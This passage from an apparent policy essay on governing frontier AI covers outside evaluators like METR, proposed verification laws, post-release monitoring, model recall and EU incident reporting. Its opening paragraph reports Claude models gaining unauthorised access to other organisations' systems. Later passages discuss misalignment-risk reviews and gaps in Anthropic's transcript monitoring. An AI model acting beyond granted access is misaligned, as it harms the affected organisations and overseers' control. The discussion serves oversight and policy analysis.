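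That view has become easier to hold since 2024. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. If this and similar evidence justifies rating potential harm as "high", AI's criticality score rises to between 2 and 3, which makes it comparable to aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and power grids. Regulators play a large part in auditing the first three, so the recommendation for public testing still holds despite the flaws in the scoring, provided one accepts the "high" rating.

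### Private reviewers inside the companies

In 2026 private organisations did much of the outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, at the companies' invitation. One of the most prominent is METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

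*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

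The reviewers had fairly narrow access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but did neither.

Anthropic then gave outside evaluators much more access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff had received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

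METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential details. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

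So a private reviewer can disagree with its host in public, and METR deserves credit for doing so, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator would not need to publish the evidence either, and the FDA releases only a summary of what it sees. But a regulator can act on secret evidence itself, while METR can only describe its conclusions and depends on others to act on them.

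*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges's point about authority shows where that comparison fails, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

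Even so, outside review had already helped before the six arrived, because preparing for it exposed a gap in Anthropic's own check. Anthropic had found three of its four security incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which included the fourth incident. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

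### Turning invitations into law

Several American states want to formalise private review through independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these as licensed, expert-led bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will designate such organisations, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

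These measures give private bodies work on catastrophic risk, the kind of highly critical work that Stein and colleagues would give to governments. Their 2024 reasoning allows private auditors to do critical work only if a public body appoints them, so a licence is not enough if the developer still picks and pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers now largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public learns. They want to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version that the evaluators examined, so evaluators would have to repeat the work whenever a developer updates its model.

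The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Stein and colleagues recommend. According to Transformer (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Developers could not withdraw the government evaluators' access, as they can with METR, because it would be a legal right.

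The government would still have to find and hire the testers. Stein and colleagues assume that the AI market has six developers, so matching METR's team of six at each one would take 36 people. That is less than a quarter of their lowest estimate, and would be enough to check a company's own tests but probably not to run many new ones. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which would give the government some time to recruit.

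## What approval before release misses, and monitoring afterwards

A regulator can test a foundation model only for harms that somebody has thought of, and nobody can list every harm a general-purpose model might do. This is probably the most serious objection to requiring approval for the model itself. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, gives a detailed version in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It thinks the FDA's methods suit specific applications best, because a tester knows what the product is for and can check whether it works. For a base model, finding every possible harm by testing may be impossible, and weighing harms against benefits, as the FDA does, is hard because there is no single benefit to measure.

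For base models, the institute suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide, because it deals with systemic risk, the danger that one failure spreads through many firms. After approving a bank, supervisors keep checking which firms depend on each other and how losses at one would reach the rest. The institute does not develop this idea in any detail, and financial supervisors have missed crises too.

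Stein and Dunlop had conceded much of the objection in their 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They wrote that the FDA concentrates on risks to life from using a product and covers systemic and novel risks less well. One of their examples is medical software that underestimated Black patients' needs because it relied on past healthcare spending, which did not reflect those needs. A trial of a single device might never reveal such an error. They also accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of a foundation model.

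In their June 2024 blog post, Stein and Dunlop explained why tests before release can miss risks. A system may perform differently in a new setting, or once someone connects it to a web browser. Two AI systems may interact in untested ways. High-school exam questions reveal something about a model's abilities but very little about its effects on society. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds a newer difficulty. Developers now usually finish training a model before they release it, and it doesn't learn from its users. If models did learn during use, tests before release would be much less useful for predicting their later behavior.

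Approval before release is still useful, because some severe harms are well known and an examiner can test for them, but it can't prove a model safe. The AI Now Institute calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, and finds that the FDA's power drops considerably once a product is on the market. A regulator therefore has the most leverage before a model is released, when it can't yet see how people will use it.

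### Connecting use to harm

Stein's fullest reply is the October 2024 paper with Bernardi and Dunlop, in which the three argue that governments should take the lead in "interconnected" monitoring. Officials would combine different kinds of information about AI in use to trace a harm to its cause, then tie what they learn to a specific remedy. For example, they might compare reports of AI-generated misinformation with logs of a model's reasoning to work out which safeguard had failed. Those logs have since become a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

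The paper divides the information into three kinds. Information on model integration and use covers which companies build on a model, in which industries and how heavily. The model's host usually has this information. The host is the company that runs the model for customers, either the developer or a cloud provider such as Microsoft. Information on application use covers what people do with a finished product, and the company that makes the product usually has it. Nobody holds all the information on impacts and incidents, so researchers and officials have to assemble it from incident reports, surveys of the people affected and economic statistics.

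CV-screening software shows why a regulator would need all three. Stein and colleagues cite tests by the journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, who found racial bias when OpenAI's GPT did this work. Suppose several vendors build screening tools on one such model. The host knows that all the vendors are its customers, but they expect it not to read applicants' CVs. Each vendor can see only its own rankings, and rejected applicants know only that they didn't get an interview.

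Errors can do much more harm when vendors share a model. Five employers might use hiring tools from different vendors, each of which wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. If the tools make mistakes independently, all five will reject the same qualified applicant about once in 3,000 cases. If they share a model and make identical mistakes, this will happen in one case in five. A regulator that assessed each vendor separately would miss the difference, because each vendor's error rate is 20 per cent either way.

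The right remedy depends on the same connections between models, tools and employers. If every tool built on the model is biased, the developer probably needs to correct the model. If only one tool is biased, the fault is more likely in that vendor's instructions or scoring. If too many employers depend on one model, a regulator might require that people review some of the rejections.

An examiner could have found the bias in this example before release by putting different names on identical CVs, but could not have known how many employers would use the model.

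### What governments could ask for

Stein and colleagues list ten or so data points that governments could start requesting. These five show the range:

| Data point | Use | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use by industry | Shows where a critical sector relies too much on AI or on one supplier | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors | US Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use |
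| Intended use of requests, such as CV screening | Helps regulators decide which uses to examine first | May also reveal gaps in the market | FDA monitoring of how people use drugs |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Help researchers study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample because users know they are sharing | Anonymised payment data sent to the UK's Office for National Statistics |
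| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures | Reports on content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Minutes per month that a host's service is down | Helps limit the harm from failures as reliance grows | Competition already rewards reliable hosts | UK financial regulator's monitoring of payment services |

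The figures on misuse would be the hardest to interpret. A company that closes few accounts may have few abusers, or it may be bad at finding them. A regulator would need to check the company's detection methods before drawing any conclusion from the number.

One of the paper's four recommendations is to request such data and hire people who can analyse it. Its first recommendation is to build up incident reporting and connect each report to information about how people were using the system. Officials could begin cheaply by collecting accounts of harm that are already public, then require reports of major incidents or appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints.

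Stein and colleagues also want governments to set up regular ways of getting information, through voluntary agreements, legal requirements and independent researchers. Voluntary agreements are quicker and more flexible than laws, but the most cooperative companies may supply most of the data. Finally, they recommend supporting technology that makes AI easier to trace, such as watermarks on AI-generated content and identifiers for AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks.

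This position paper tests no monitoring scheme. Its evidence comes from other industries, where the results are mixed. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. The 2023 report credits incident monitoring with helping to cut the risk of death in aviation by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, though other improvements probably contributed. Incidents are often harder to notice in AI than in aviation, because an unfair rejection looks much like a fair one.

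### Obstacles to monitoring

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle, because people type private things into chatbots. Stein and Dunlop warned in their blog post that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. One way they mentioned to reduce this danger is to monitor only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would still cover CV screening if regulators counted hiring as high-risk. Most of the proposed data points are totals that contain no personal information, so a government could learn a good deal without reading anyone's chats.

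Monitoring after release also needs funding. Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, and cite a study of drug companies' research on their own products after sale. Independent researchers avoid that conflict of interest, but they need money and access to data that companies usually keep private.

How much to keep secret is harder to settle, because both openness and confidentiality can do harm. Competitors could use detailed usage figures to find customers, and criminals could learn from detailed incident reports which attacks work. But where governments have promised companies complete confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. A reasonable compromise would be to give regulators the details and publish the totals, delaying publication where the information could help an attacker.

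Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. If users rent those computers from a cloud company, that company could still supply data to a regulator. If they run the model on their own hardware, the regulator would have to collect information from a great many small users. Officials could still look for harm in surveys or incident reports, but they would struggle to connect it to a particular model.

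### Withdrawing a model after release

Monitoring does little good unless somebody can act on the results. Stein and Dunlop wanted regulators to have that power, but they listed the "limited possibility for recall" among the difficulties of governing foundation models and did not settle how a recall would work.

The United States has since shown that a government can force a developer to withdraw a hosted model. According to Lawfare's October analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Withdrawing a hosted model is in one respect easier than recalling a medical device, because customers reach the model through computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, while the FDA may need to trace thousands of devices to hospitals and patients.

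Easy withdrawal is also a risk, because every product that depends on the model may stop working at once. This is a good reason to collect the data on use by industry before an emergency. Officials who knew that hospitals relied on a model could give the hospitals time to switch to another, or suspend only the dangerous functions.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of open weights. A government could make the model harder to get by ordering websites to stop offering the files and cloud companies to stop running them, but private copies would remain. It is also often hard to trace where the components of an AI system came from, according to the AI Now Institute. If a company retrained an open model and sold it under another name, its customers might not know that a recall applied to them.

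Open weights therefore strengthen the case for requiring approval before release. An examiner will miss some harms, and the regulator can't rely on monitoring and recall to address them in open-weight models.

### Monitoring in 2026

The EU's rules are the most detailed discussed here, but it has delayed much of the system around them. Article 72 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems perform after sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the rule on serious incidents. A provider must report an incident to national authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for the most widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate and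 take corrective action, and the authorities have seven days to take their own measures.

It is unclear whether these two articles already apply. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems. When the European Commission proposed the delay, Euronews (2025) reported that it would cover tools for analysing CVs. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for such uses is 2 December 2027, and the postponement concerns the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so on paper they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* includes monitoring and incident reporting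 among the duties that start in late 2027, which seems the more practical reading.

The same law could eventually help with the CV-screening problem. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk product to agree in writing what information and technical access the product's maker will get. Suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. But the information goes to the product's maker, so a regulator would still have to find out which vendors share a model.

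The Act's separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk is already in force. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers must send these reports to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and that the Commission has published a template for them. California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. These laws work better for sudden, visible failures than for gradual or scattered harms, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

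AI companies also publish some data on use voluntarily. Stein compared several of these sources in the 2026 study of agent tools. Computing and mathematical work made up 6.5 per cent of use on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, about 37 per cent on ChatGPT and 58 per cent on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. The products have different users, but the measurements also differ. Microsoft's method spread general activities across several occupations, and OpenRouter's figure is a share of the text processed, not of conversations. A government would get a much clearer comparison if it could require every company to use the same measure.

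Stein's own study tracks tools that developers publish for AI agents, so it does not rely on the companies. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. The number of servers, or packages of tools, that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The AI Security Institute has been developing this monitoring with the Bank of England, so it is the closest Stein's work has come to a trial of the 2024 proposals.

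The method gives early warning of what agents may be able to do, but it is a weak measure of their actual behaviour. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool. The estimates also assume that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it. Stein expects the method to become less informative as agents rely more on general tools such as web browsers, and to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them. By February 2026, 62 per cent of new servers already showed signs that an AI had helped to write them.

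CV screening would be easy to miss in this data. Tools for education, human resources and professional development together made up only about 1 per cent of those Stein found. Employers may be screening applicants with private software or a general-purpose browser tool, and neither use would show up in a count of public tools.
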